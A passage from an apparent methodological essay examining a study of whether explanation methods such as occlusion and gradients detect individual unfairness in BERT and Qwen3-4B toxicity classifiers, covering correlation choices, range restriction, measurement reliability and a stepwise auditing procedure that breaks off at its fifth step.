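Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that signed scores have to get the direction of a word's effect right, while attention weights and L2 norms do not. But their occlusion results show that an accurate sign does little harm. Taking the absolute value of the occlusion scores changed their correlation with fairness only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.66 on BERT and from 0.27 to 0.26 on Qwen3-4B.

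Occlusion scores are real changes in the output, whereas the mean of a plain gradient corresponds to no meaningful change in the text. The other gradient methods fall in between. Input × gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the embedding before averaging, estimates, up to a constant, how the output would change if the embedding became zero. Integrated Gradients estimates a similar change more accurately. On BERT, the advantage of the L2 norm over the mean shrank as the signed score got closer to a real effect, from 0.44 for the plain gradient to 0.19 for input × gradient and 0.12 for Integrated Gradients. This pattern doesn't always hold, because the mean also did very badly for DeepLift on BERT and for Integrated Gradients on Qwen3-4B.

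Independent evidence supports using magnitudes. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted artificial tokens that determined the correct label into part of a dataset, trained models on it, and checked whether those tokens received the highest scores. With BERT, the gradient's L2 norm found 87% to 100% of them, depending on the dataset and the type of shortcut, while the signed mean found only 34% to 46%. The advantage was less consistent with LSTMs, an older type of network. For a single-token shortcut in toxic comments, the signed mean found 59% and the L2 norm only 37%. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because some of its connections skip layers.

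### Pearson or rank correlation

Wang and colleagues used Pearson correlations to test how well explanation methods detect unfairness, which favours methods that find the largest cases. Suppose five predictions have reliance scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, and individual unfairness of 0.004, 0.003, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.30. The Pearson correlation is above 0.99 because the last prediction has by far the largest value in both lists. The rank correlation is zero because the other four are in reverse order.

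The Pearson correlation is the better guide here for a team that wants to catch the worst predictions. The order of the other four hardly matters, since no swap moves any of them by even half a percentage point. But a Pearson correlation can depend on two or three unusual comments, and a tester who reports only that number would not notice. Reporting both correlations, along with the share of biased predictions among the highest reliance scores, would show whether the result depends on a few comments.

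Wang and colleagues tried normalising the attribution scores but got the best results from the raw ones. Normalising makes scores comparable within a comment, but it can remove differences between comments. For example, if "Muslim" scores 0.27 and the other words' scores add up to 0.27, its normalised share is one half. Its share is the same if both figures are 0.01, although the word then has almost no effect.

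### Faithfulness and detection

Wang and colleagues examined whether a tester could choose an explanation method from its published faithfulness results, without measuring unfairness. They used two common measures of faithfulness. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the probability of the predicted class falls when the highest-scoring tokens are blanked out, so higher values are better. *Sufficiency* is how far that probability falls when only those tokens remain, so lower values are better. They averaged the results over the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, as *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) did.

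In the comment about the neighbour, blanking out just "Muslim" lowers the probability from 0.62 to 0.35, so the word's comprehensiveness is 0.27. If the classifier gave "Muslim" alone a probability of 0.55, sufficiency would be 0.07. The table compares some of the methods on both models. FC is the fairness correlation.

| Method | BERT: FC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Qwen3-4B: FC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
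|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 13.16 | −0.90 | 0.27 | 20.05 | 13.73 |
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 22.48 | 20.36 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | 16.08 | −2.77 | not run | not run | not run |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 10.68 | −0.36 | 0.04 | 14.21 | 16.12 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 4.81 | 3.02 | 0.25 | 12.33 | 16.86 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.77 | 6.16 | 0.06 | 11.41 | 17.50 |
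| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 4.82 | 2.99 | 0.32 | 12.30 | 16.09 |

DecompX was the most faithful method on BERT by both measures but only a middling detector of unfairness. Absolute occlusion was the best detector but had almost the lowest comprehensiveness, probably because it also ranks words highly when they count strongly against the prediction. Blanking out those words raises the prediction's probability, which offsets the effect of blanking out the others.

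Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no clear link between faithfulness and detection. Their figures support this for BERT, where the rank correlation between comprehensiveness and fairness correlation is −0.04 across the 15 methods. For Qwen3-4B it is 0.56, so comprehensiveness had some predictive value there, though the evidence is weak because there are only 15 methods and many are variants of one another. The rank correlation for sufficiency, counting lower values as better, is about 0.2 on both models. A tester who relied on faithfulness alone could have chosen a poor method on Qwen3-4B, because the mean version of Integrated Gradients had the third-highest comprehensiveness but a fairness correlation of 0.04.

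The study gives two reasons for the mismatch. First, faithfulness measures use the scores of all tokens, while the fairness correlation uses only those of the sensitive tokens. Second, faithfulness measures blank words out, while the individual unfairness measure replaces one group with another. The second reason cannot explain much of the mismatch on BERT, because occlusion also blanks words out and was one of the best detectors.

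A further reason comes from *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022), which shows that comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on how the scores rank the tokens within a text. Multiplying every score in one comment by ten would leave both measures unchanged. But the fairness correlation compares a group term's score in one comment with its scores in others, so a method can rank the words of every comment perfectly and still be useless for deciding which comments to flag.

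### How much agreement is guaranteed

Occlusion and individual unfairness both change the group term and compare the result with the same original probability, so they are likely to agree to some extent regardless of the model.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for two groups. Individual unfairness is then the absolute difference between the occlusion scores of the two groups' terms, $r_g$ and $r_{g'}$. Suppose that the two scores vary equally from comment to comment and have a correlation of $c$ with each other. Before taking absolute values, the correlation between occlusion and the effect of the swap is

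$$\mathrm{corr}(r_g,\;r_g-r_{g'})=\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

If the two scores are unrelated, the correlation is 0.71. If they are also normally distributed around zero, taking absolute values of both quantities lowers it to 0.46. An auditor who knows nothing about how the model treats the other group would therefore still find a moderate correlation.

This agreement is real, because a word that changes the output a lot when removed often does so when replaced too. But it is mainly evidence that two ways of editing a sentence have related effects, and much weaker evidence about explanation methods in general. The formula also gives one possible reason why occlusion did worse on Qwen3-4B. If the effects of "black" and "white" on the output rise and fall together, with $c$ at 0.9, the correlation is only 0.22 even though occlusion works perfectly. Computing occlusion scores for the swapped comments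 as well would show whether this happened.

Zhou and Shah describe the same problem in tests of faithfulness. One popular test deletes each word in turn and checks whether deleting words with higher attribution scores changes the model's output more. Occlusion uses the size of that change as its attribution score, so it gets a perfect result by definition. On a sentiment classifier, it scored exactly 1, and the next best method scored 0.527. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who trusts such a measure would use any other explanation method. In the fairness correlation, individual unfairness itself would get the perfect result, and anyone who can run the swaps already has it.

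The results for gradients and attention are more informative than those for occlusion, because these methods use only the original comment and so share no edit with the swap test. Attention reached 0.62 on BERT, and the L2 norm of the gradient reached 0.50 on BERT and 0.32 on Qwen3-4B. The finding that some attribution scores track individual unfairness therefore does not depend on occlusion.

### What an explanation adds to a swap

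A tester who can swap the group terms has little reason to estimate the effect from an explanation. Explanations don't save computing time either. The table gives the average time per comment on powerful graphics processors (Nvidia H100s).

| Method | BERT (seconds) | Qwen3-4B (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.027 | 0.112 |
| Gradient | 0.026 | 0.237 |
| DeepLift | 0.027 | 0.323 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.064 | 1.784 |
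| Kernel SHAP | 0.138 | 1.374 |
| Occlusion | 0.330 | 4.204 |

Integrated Gradients also needed about 102 gigabytes of memory on Qwen3-4B, spread over two processors, compared with 16 to 24 for the other methods.

For two groups, a swap test needs one extra run of the model per comment. Attention scores also come from a single run, so a swap should take roughly 0.11 seconds on Qwen3-4B. Checking 100,000 comments would take about three hours with swaps, nearly seven with gradients and almost five days with occlusion. A tester who only wants the reliance score could blank out just the group terms, which would cut occlusion to about one run per comment. But occlusion would then take as long as the swap and measure unfairness less directly.

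Explanations are more useful for comments that have no sensible swapped version. But the fairness correlation can only include comments that do have one, so a tester has to assume that the method works equally well on the rest.

Explanations might also help when the list of group terms is incomplete. The study's test with just five pronouns suggests that an auditor can get useful reliance scores without a complete list. But an auditor could also swap just those five pronouns, so the test doesn't show that explanations work better than swaps when the list is short. A fair comparison would use the same short list for both methods and check their results against unfairness measured with the full list.

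The strongest argument for explanations is that they can reveal bias from words that are not on the list. *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* describes a model trained to reduce direct bias against the word "Muslim" that still wrongly labels a statement as hate speech because it puts too much weight on "quran". Swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" would miss this bias, but someone reading the scores for the whole sentence might notice it. The fairness correlation does not measure this benefit either, since reliance scores leave out every token that is not on the list.

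### Other tasks and models

Wang and colleagues found broadly similar patterns for gender and religion, the Jigsaw comments and the other models. They also tested detection on a different task, classifying the sentiment of 1,000 tweets that mention men or women. Some methods, including occlusion and the L2 variants, again had high fairness correlations.

Another check used Qwen2.5-3B and a version of Llama 3.2, which, unlike the models in the main study, had not been trained to follow human values. The Qwen model had been trained to follow instructions, but the Llama model had not. Occlusion again did well for race.

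These checks make it less likely that the main result holds only for one dataset or one kind of training. They are less helpful for choosing a method, because it is easier to find some that work when there are about 15 to try. A tester who picks the best method on one set of comments should confirm the result on a separate set, since the highest of many noisy correlations is usually higher than its true value.

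### Explanations for human auditors

People often read explanations themselves, and the automatic test does not show whether that helps. Wang and colleagues ran a small study with six annotators and 48 comments about race, half classified by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B. For each comment, the annotators first judged its toxicity. They then saw three explanations, either all with signs or all without, and rated how easy each was to interpret and how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The researchers correlated the bias ratings with individual unfairness.

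| Explanation | Signed? | Correlation with individual unfairness | Ease of interpretation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | no | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention | no | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion | yes | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| Kernel SHAP | yes | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Input × gradient, L2 | no | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Input × gradient, mean | yes | −0.08 | 2.4 |

Annotators found the L2 version of input × gradient easiest to interpret, but it barely helped them identify unfair predictions. Attention was the hardest to interpret but one of the most helpful. Four of the six annotators said that explanations without signs helped them more, partly because these seemed less noisy.

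The sample is too small to rank the methods. Treating the 48 comments as independent observations gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.64 for absolute occlusion, which includes the results for attention, ordinary occlusion and Kernel SHAP. The model also classified all 48 comments correctly, so the study does not show whether explanations help people notice bias that leads to an error.

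The study also had no condition in which annotators rated bias without seeing an explanation. The annotators may have recognised some suspicious predictions from the comment and the model's answer alone. Zhou and Shah argue that researchers should judge explanations by whether they make a measurable difference in practice, which requires a comparison with people who see no explanation.

### Low correlations in debiased models

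Wang and colleagues report that correlations were low mainly where individual unfairness was small, as in models trained with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds copies of the training examples with the group terms swapped. For race on Civil Comments, CDA reduced BERT's average individual unfairness from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points.

They argue that detection matters less in such models because there are fewer biased predictions to find, so the low correlations are not serious evidence against the explanation methods. Of the debiased models, their main results therefore include only those where individual unfairness remained high. They assume here that the explanations work as well on the CDA models as on the others.

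## Why the correlation falls when biased predictions are rare

Retraining a classifier to be less biased can lower the correlation between its reliance scores and fairness measures, even if the explanation method works as well as before. The correlation depends on how much unfairness varies across predictions, relative to variation in the other factors that affect reliance scores. When biased predictions become rare, unfairness usually varies less, but the other factors may vary as much as before.

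### Less variation, the same noise

Suppose that a prediction's reliance score $E$ depends on its individual unfairness $U$ in a straight line, plus noise:

$$E=a+bU+\varepsilon$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ covers whatever moves the score for reasons unrelated to unfairness. Some of it is random error in the explanation method, and some is real, such as a classifier's reaction to any mention of religion. Because the noise is unrelated to $U$, the covariance of $E$ and $U$ is $b\,\mathrm{var}(U)$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, for a positive $b$:

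$$r=\frac{b\,\mathrm{sd}(U)}{\sqrt{b^2\,\mathrm{var}(U)+\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon)}}$$

Suppose a classifier's individual unfairness has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, each point of unfairness adds 1.5 points to the reliance score, and noise in the score has a standard deviation of 8 points. Unfairness then contributes a standard deviation of 6 points to the scores, their total standard deviation is $\sqrt{6^2+8^2}=10$ points, and the correlation between unfairness and the score is $6/10=0.60$.

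Now suppose retraining shrinks the standard deviation of unfairness to 1 point. Unfairness then contributes only 1.5 points of spread, the total spread is $\sqrt{1.5^2+8^2}=8.14$, and the correlation falls to 0.18. The explanation method hasn't changed, since a point of unfairness still adds 1.5 points to the score and the noise is the same.

A tester can do this calculation without knowing $b$ or the noise. If the spread of unfairness shrinks to a fraction $u$ of what it was, the new correlation is

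$$r'=\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

The table applies the formula to three starting correlations.

| Spread of unfairness, compared with the original | Starting at 0.30 | Starting at 0.60 | Starting at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| One quarter | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| One tenth | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Medical researchers have long misread this effect. In *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, Bland and Altman (2011) discuss a study of 150 diabetic patients in which waist size and body mass index (BMI) had a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was weak or absent among patients with a BMI between 25 and 35, and the researchers treated this as a fact about those patients rather than an effect of the narrow BMI range. When Bland and Altman split another sample, with a correlation of 0.82, into four BMI ranges, the correlation was lower in every range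 than in the whole sample. They note that the correlation would have to be zero if everyone had the same BMI.

Bland and Altman prefer regression because, apart from random variation, the fitted line stays the same when the range narrows. In the example, a tester who regressed reliance on unfairness would find a slope of about 1.5 for both classifiers, but the estimate would be less precise for the retrained one. With 1,000 predictions, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1.38 to 1.62 before retraining and 1.00 to 2.00 afterwards.

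Switching to a rank correlation does not solve the problem. Abelin, Marinov and colleagues (2014), in *A ratiometric-based measure of gene co-expression*, simulated two genes, with the activity of one always equal to twice that of the other plus constant noise. As they narrowed the range of activity, the squared Pearson and Spearman correlations both fell, although the relationship between the genes stayed the same.

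### When the noise changes too

The formula for $r'$ assumes that the noise stays constant. If the noise shrinks to a fraction $v$ of its original spread, the formula becomes

$$r'=\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,v^2+r^2u^2}}$$

The correlation depends only on the ratio of $u$ to $v$. If unfairness shrinks to a quarter and the noise to a half, a correlation of 0.60 falls to 0.35. It would fall to 0.18 if the noise didn't shrink, and stay at 0.60 if the noise also shrank to a quarter.

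Retraining could easily reduce the noise, because a classifier that has learned to ignore religious terms will have small occlusion scores for "Muslim" in every comment, and the part of those scores unrelated to unfairness will be small too. But error from estimating Shapley values with too few samples might shrink less. A tester can check by comparing the scores' scatter around the fitted line in the original and retrained models.

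Noise can also vary within one dataset. Mumm, Scheffler and Hermanussen (2022), in *Locally structured correlation (LSC) plots describe inhomogeneity*, studied BMI and hip circumference in 6,313 German adults. The two measures agreed closely in slim people and less closely in obese people, so a formula that assumes equal scatter would be wrong for both groups. Reliance scores may likewise scatter less among predictions with little unfairness. If they do, removing the most biased predictions will lower the correlation by less than the constant-noise formula predicts.

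### Noise in the unfairness measure

So far, we have assumed that the tester measures unfairness perfectly. In practice, unnatural swaps, random variation between runs, and the choice of words to swap in ("Black" or "African American", for example) all add error.

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how far such errors lower a correlation. With $R_E$ and $R_U$ for the reliability of the reliance scores and of the unfairness measure,

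$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_E\,R_U},\qquad R_U=\frac{\mathrm{var}(U)}{\mathrm{var}(U)+\mathrm{var}(\text{error})}$$

The reliability of an unfairness measure depends on how widely true unfairness varies. Suppose the measure in the earlier example has a random error of 1 percentage point. When true unfairness has a spread of 4 points, the reliability is 16/17, or 0.94, and the correlation only falls from 0.60 to 0.58. When the spread is 1 point, the reliability is 0.50 and the correlation falls from 0.18 to 0.13. Only $R_U$ applies here because the 0.60 and 0.18 already include the noise in the reliance scores. The correlation is therefore lower for a classifier with little bias, both because there is less unfairness to track and because the same error makes up more of the measured unfairness.

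A tester can estimate the reliability by measuring unfairness twice, with two different sets of swapped words, and correlating the results. If the errors in the two measurements are independent and equally large, that correlation is the reliability. The tester can then use it to correct the observed correlation, although a correction based on a poor estimate can make the result less accurate.

Spearman's formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Occlusion and swapping break this assumption when the model's output varies between runs, because both effects are calculated by subtracting a second probability from the same original one. If the original probability is too high, both effects look too large. With an unbiased model, two groups and equally noisy runs, this shared error alone would give the occlusion and swap effects a correlation of 0.50, or about 0.22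 after taking absolute values. Noise could therefore make a useless score look moderately good. Running the original comment twice, once for each measure, removes the problem.

### A yes/no detector

A team that flags predictions for review must make a yes/no decision about each one. For example, a detector might flag 80% of biased predictions (its sensitivity) and wrongly flag 10% of the others. The table shows its results for 1,000 predictions when 10% are biased and when only 1% are.

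| | 10% biased | 1% biased |
|---|---|---|
| Biased predictions | 100 | 10 |
| Biased predictions flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Unbiased predictions flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 47% | 7.5% |
| Phi coefficient | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Flagged comments to read per biased prediction found | 2.1 | 13.4 |
| Precision compared with picking at random | 4.7 times | 7.5 times |

The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation between two yes/no variables, here whether a prediction is biased and whether the detector flags it. When the share of biased predictions drops from 10% to 1%, phi falls by more than half, although the detector is the same. The formula for restricted range gives almost the same drop. The standard deviation of a yes/no variable with a share $p$ of yes values is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.30 at 10% and 0.10 at 1%, and by the formula that reduction would lower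 phi from 0.56 to 0.22.

The values in the last row of the table move in the opposite direction. A moderator who checked 107 of the less biased classifier's predictions at random would expect to find about one that was biased, while the detector's 107 flags include eight. The detector's advantage over random checking has grown, even though most of its flags are now wrong.

The number of flags also limits the correlation. If a detector always flags half of all predictions, and 10% are biased, phi cannot exceed 0.33 even if the detector catches every biased one. If 1% are biased, the limit is 0.10. This probably helps explain a result of Wang and colleagues for Qwen3-4B. Predictions with above-median gradient scores contained 98% of the measured unfairness, but splitting the scores at the median gave a fairness correlation of only 0.194, compared with 0.32 for the scores themselves.

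A detector may flag so few predictions that the correlation can't be computed. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to judge which of its 4,000 predictions relied on bias, it flagged 86, all "toxic" predictions. Because it flagged none of the "not toxic" predictions, the flag did not vary among them and the correlation for that group was undefined.

### Small samples and the floor

A lower correlation is also harder to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a correlation of $r$ significant at the 5% level, a tester needs roughly

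$$n\approx 3+\left(\frac{2.8}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2$$

predictions, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For small correlations, this is about $8/r^2$, so halving the correlation quadruples the sample. A correlation of 0.60 needs about 20 predictions, and the 0.18 that remains after the spread of unfairness shrinks to a quarter needs about 230. A correlation of 0.05 needs more than 3,000.

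These numbers apply to each cell separately if the tester wants a clear result in every cell. If a classifier calls only 100 comments about a group toxic, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.18 in that cell is about 43%.

Correlation estimates from small samples also vary a lot. *Beyond Correlation* (Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines, 2024) studies software that predicts how people will rate the quality of speech recordings and images. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.80, estimates became stable only with about 100 or more data points. Several standard datasets in that field have 25 to 60 distinct test conditions.

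Small cells also raise the chance level of the averaged absolute correlations that Wang and colleagues report. When there is no relationship, the correlation in a cell of $n$ predictions varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The average absolute value of a normally distributed error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80, times its standard deviation, so the reported average would be about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$ by chance alone. Adding more cells makes the average less variable but does not lower this chance level.

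For the race test, the floor is 0.025 if the four cells are equal in size and higher if they are not. Five of the methods tested on Qwen3-4B reached only 0.02 to 0.04, about what random scores would have reached.

The floor also hides changes in weak correlations. In cells of 100 predictions, true correlations of 0 and 0.03 would both produce an average absolute correlation of about 0.08. A tester can avoid this by taking the absolute values of the reliance scores before computing the correlations, then averaging the correlations with their signs. That average is centred on zero when there is no relationship.

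### An oximeter tested on healthy people

A low correlation can be hard to interpret when the measured values span a narrow range, as a recent medical study shows. In *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring*, Ramírez, Toro and colleagues (2026) compared a cheap wristband with a clinical monitor in healthy volunteers aged 19 to 28, taking 30 measurements at rest and 20 after a short run. For heart rate, the correlation between the two devices was 0.98 at rest and 0.99 after the run. For oxygen saturation (the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen), it was 0.35 and 0.21, although the average error was only 1.64% and 2.98%.

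Ramírez and colleagues originally blamed the sensor's settings. After a reviewer questioned the result, they concluded that the main cause was range restriction, because healthy people have nearly identical oxygen levels. The clinical monitor's readings ranged from 94% to 100% at rest, with a standard deviation of 1.35 percentage points, and from 96% to 99% after the run, with a standard deviation of 0.88.

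Ramírez and colleagues are only partly right to attribute the low correlations to the volunteers and not to the instrument. The correlations were low because the volunteers' saturation varied little compared with the wristband's errors. The differences between the two devices had a standard deviation of 2.58 points at rest and 3.82 after the run. If those errors were unrelated to the true level, the expected correlations would be 0.46 and 0.22, fairly close to the observed ones. With the same error as at rest, the correlation would be about 0.89 in patients whose saturation varied by 5 points. But a wristband with an error of only 0.5 points would have reached 0.94 in the same healthy volunteers at rest.

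The small average error is weak evidence too. A broken display that always showed the volunteers' average saturation would have had an average error of at most about 1.4% at rest and 0.9% after the run, both smaller than the wristband's. When nearly everyone has the same value, a device can have a small error without measuring anything. Likewise, small reliance scores on a classifier with almost no bias do not show that the explanation method would detect bias if there were any.

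Range restriction can also occur alongside a real fault. The wristband became less accurate after exercise, and five of the 20 readings were wrong by 5 points or more. The narrower range alone would have lowered the expected correlation from 0.46 to 0.32, and the larger errors account for the rest of the drop, to 0.22. Ramírez and colleagues recognise this fault and acknowledge that range restriction is not evidence that the device works below 94%, where accuracy matters most for patients and where they had no data.

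### Translation and summarisation metrics

Machine translation researchers met the same problem when they tested metrics, the automatic quality scores that stand in for human ratings. The best-known metric, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. Organisers of an annual competition check the metrics by correlating them with human ratings across the competing systems.

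In 2019, the best translation metrics had correlations of around 0.9 across all systems. But for seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as the organisers narrowed the comparison to the best systems, and it was near zero or negative with only the top four. The metrics seemed to fail on high-quality translations.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, tested this by computing the correlation for every group of four neighbouring systems in the ranking. The results were unstable from the worst systems to the best. For German to English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems. Mathur and colleagues attribute much of this instability to small samples of systems close in quality, so it was not specific to good translations.

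They also found the reverse effect, in which outliers raise a correlation by widening the range. A metric called YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 across 22 English-to-German translation systems, but −0.01 after they removed two outliers.

Rare but extreme bias can have the same effect on a fairness correlation. If 1% of predictions have an individual unfairness of 40 percentage points and the rest have none, the average unfairness is only 0.4 points, but the standard deviation is 4 points, the same as in the opening example, where the correlation was 0.60. A low average therefore doesn't guarantee a narrow range. With 1,000 predictions, the whole correlation would depend on ten of them.

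Mathur and colleagues recommend removing outliers before computing the correlation. This is bad advice for a fairness test because the outliers are the cases the tester wants to find. Their method removes values whose distance from the median is large relative to the typical distance. If most predictions have almost no unfairness, the typical distance is close to zero, so the method would discard nearly every biased prediction. Reporting the correlation with and without the outliers is safer.

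A narrower comparison doesn't always lower the correlation. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) compared metrics with human judgements for progressively smaller sets of the best summarisation systems. Some correlations fell below zero. But for systems that build summaries from sentences in the original text, several metrics agreed better with human judgements as the set shrank. With so few systems, chance could explain these exceptions, and Bhandari and colleagues did no significance tests. Testers should still check for a drop rather than assume one.

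### Weak for the job all the same

Range restriction can explain a low correlation without making the scores any more useful. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) make this point in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* about ROUGE, which scores a summary by its word overlap with a human-written one. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how often two measures agree or disagree about the order of a pair of systems. Across all pairs of systems, ROUGE's correlation with human judgements was 0.45 on one dataset and 0.73 on another. For pairs whose ROUGE scores differed by less than half a point, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.

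Recent papers reported an average improvement of half a point, so the close pairs are the ones researchers use ROUGE to compare. The standard test made ROUGE look better for this purpose than it was because it included a wide range of systems. The correlation also fell for BERTScore, a newer metric that compares meanings with a neural network, from 0.77 across all pairs to 0.42 for the closest fifth. These estimates are rough, because the human judgements were noisy and the closest fifth on that dataset is only about 24 pairs. But whatever the cause, ROUGE is little help in choosing between two similar systems.

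The same applies to a moderation team that wants to find a retrained classifier's remaining biased predictions. The explanation method is as good as it was before retraining, but it is now a poor way to find the worst cases. In the example at the start, an extra 10 points of reliance went with an extra 2.4 points of unfairness before retraining, but only 0.23 points afterwards. If both quantities were roughly normally distributed, the 10% of predictions with the highest reliance scores would include 39% of the most unfair tenth before retraining and 17% afterwards, compared with 10% for a random selection.

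Ragano and colleagues propose a measure that counts only pairs whose human ratings clearly differ, while Deutsch and colleagues want to test metrics on pairs with similar scores. Both proposals make sense for fairness tests, though they seem to conflict. A tester should leave out pairs of predictions whose unfairness differs by less than the measurement error, because they can't show whether an explanation method ranks predictions correctly. For the remaining pairs, the tester can report how often the reliance scores give the correct ranking, with separate results for pairs that are far apart and pairs that are close. If a classifier has little bias, nearly all the remaining pairs may be close, and then the result for close pairs is the one that matters to the team using it.

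## Deciding between absent bias and a weak explanation

When a classifier looks fair and its reliance scores barely correlate with unfairness, either the classifier has little bias or the explanation method is bad at finding it. A tester can usually narrow this down in five steps, taken in order because later steps use results from earlier ones. The invented examples continue with the classifier whose retraining cut the standard deviation of individual unfairness from 4 percentage points to 1 and the correlation from 0.60 to 0.18.

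### Step 1: Report how much unfairness there is and where it lies

A low average can hide a few extreme cases, so the tester should report the average, the standard deviation, the 95th and 99th percentiles, and the number of predictions above one or two fixed thresholds, such as 5 and 10 points. Each figure needs a confidence interval, which the tester can get by repeatedly resampling the comments and recalculating. If several comments come from the same thread or template, the tester should resample whole threads or templates, because near-copies add little information. The tester should also break the figures down by predicted class and group, as with the correlations, but the 99th percentile for a subset of 100 comments depends on only one or two of them.

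### Step 2: Check that the unfairness measure agrees with itself

The next question is whether the differences in unfairness are real. The tester measures each comment at least twice, using different words for the same groups, and compares the disagreement within comments with the differences between them. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, study numbers computed from trained models and estimate the reliability of an average of $K$ measurements as

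$$\hat\rho_K=1-\frac{\mathrm{MSW}}{\mathrm{MSB}}$$

MSW is the average variance among the repeated measurements of one comment, and MSB is $K$ times the variance of the comments' averages. Suppose we use two word lists, and the measurements from each have an error with a standard deviation of 1 point. MSB is then about $2\times16+1=33$ for the original classifier and about 3 for the retrained one, which gives reliabilities of 0.97 and 0.67.

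Reliability limits how high the correlation can go. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, point out that even a metric that predicted a translation system's true quality exactly would correlate below 1 with human ratings, because the ratings are noisy. The limit is the square root of the reliability, so the highest possible correlation for the retrained classifier is 0.82.

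A tester must also decide what counts as noise. Li and Ni average over a factor only if the reported result does not name its setting and any setting could stand in for another. By that rule, "black" and "African American" are interchangeable in a claim about race, but prompts with and without worked examples are different tests. In one of their comparisons of language models, averaging over the two prompt settings hid the fact that Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples but trailed it by 16.6 points with two.

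If the model's output varies between runs, the reliance scores and the unfairness values should come from separate runs so that they don't share the same random error. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, shows how much shared error can matter, using an archive of 262 online experiments in which the task was to choose a quick metric that predicts a slow one. A simple method's apparent reward was 0.562 when each decision and its payoff were based on data from the same customers, and 0.249 when they were based on data from different customers.

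### Step 3: Compare slopes and scatter

The correlation depends on the spread of unfairness, the slope (the change in the reliance score per point of unfairness) and the scatter around the fitted line. Only the slope and the scatter describe how the scores respond to unfairness, so the tester should compare those between the original and retrained classifiers.

Noise in the unfairness measure complicates this because it flattens the measured slope to the true slope multiplied by the measure's reliability. In the example, both classifiers have a true slope of 1.5, but with reliabilities of 0.97 and 0.67, a tester would find slopes of about 1.45 and 1.00. The explanation would appear to have lost a third of its sensitivity. Dividing each measured slope by its reliability brings both back to 1.5, provided the reliability is well above zero.

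Slopes are comparable only if the scores share units. Occlusion scores and Shapley values are changes in the model's output, so they can be compared between classifiers as long as both are in probabilities or both in log-odds. Gradient norms also depend on the scale of the embeddings. If retraining doubled every embedding and halved the weights applied to them, the classifier's outputs would stay the same but its gradients would be half as large. Attention weights depend on how many tokens they are divided among.

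Dividing the scatter by the slope avoids the problem, because the score's own units cancel. The result is the noise expressed in points of unfairness. In the example it is $8/1.5=5.3$ points for both classifiers. A gradient norm with a slope of 0.002 and a scatter of 0.01 would have a noise of 5 points, so it would be about as good as occlusion despite the tiny numbers. With $N$ for this noise, the correlation is

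$$r=\frac{\mathrm{sd}(U)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(U)+N^2}}$$

If the interval for the slope includes zero, the data put no upper limit on $N$, and the tester cannot tell a working explanation from a useless one, however precisely they know the other numbers.

### Step 4: Test detection at fixed thresholds

A team that wants to find biased predictions needs to know how many it would catch. The tester should choose a threshold in points, use it for both classifiers and report the sensitivity and precision at a stated number of flags. The AUC summarises ranking quality as the probability that a randomly chosen biased prediction has a higher reliance score than a randomly chosen unbiased one. A score that ranks no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

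A drop in the number of biased predictions lowers precision, but does not by itself lower sensitivity or AUC. Sensitivity and AUC can still fall if the remaining cases are milder, so it helps to report results separately for cases of similar severity, such as 5 to 10 points.

When few biased predictions remain, these figures are very uncertain. If a method flags eight out of ten biased predictions, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 44% to 97%. Narrowing that to about 10 points either way takes around 60 biased predictions, which means checking some 6,000 comments if 1% are biased. Swaps take little enough computation that the tester can run them on a large pool, then compute the slower explanations only for the biased predictions and a random sample of the rest. Sensitivity and AUC are still valid in such a sample, but the tester has to reweight precision to the true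 proportions.

### Step 5: Compare the correlation with the one that range restriction predicts

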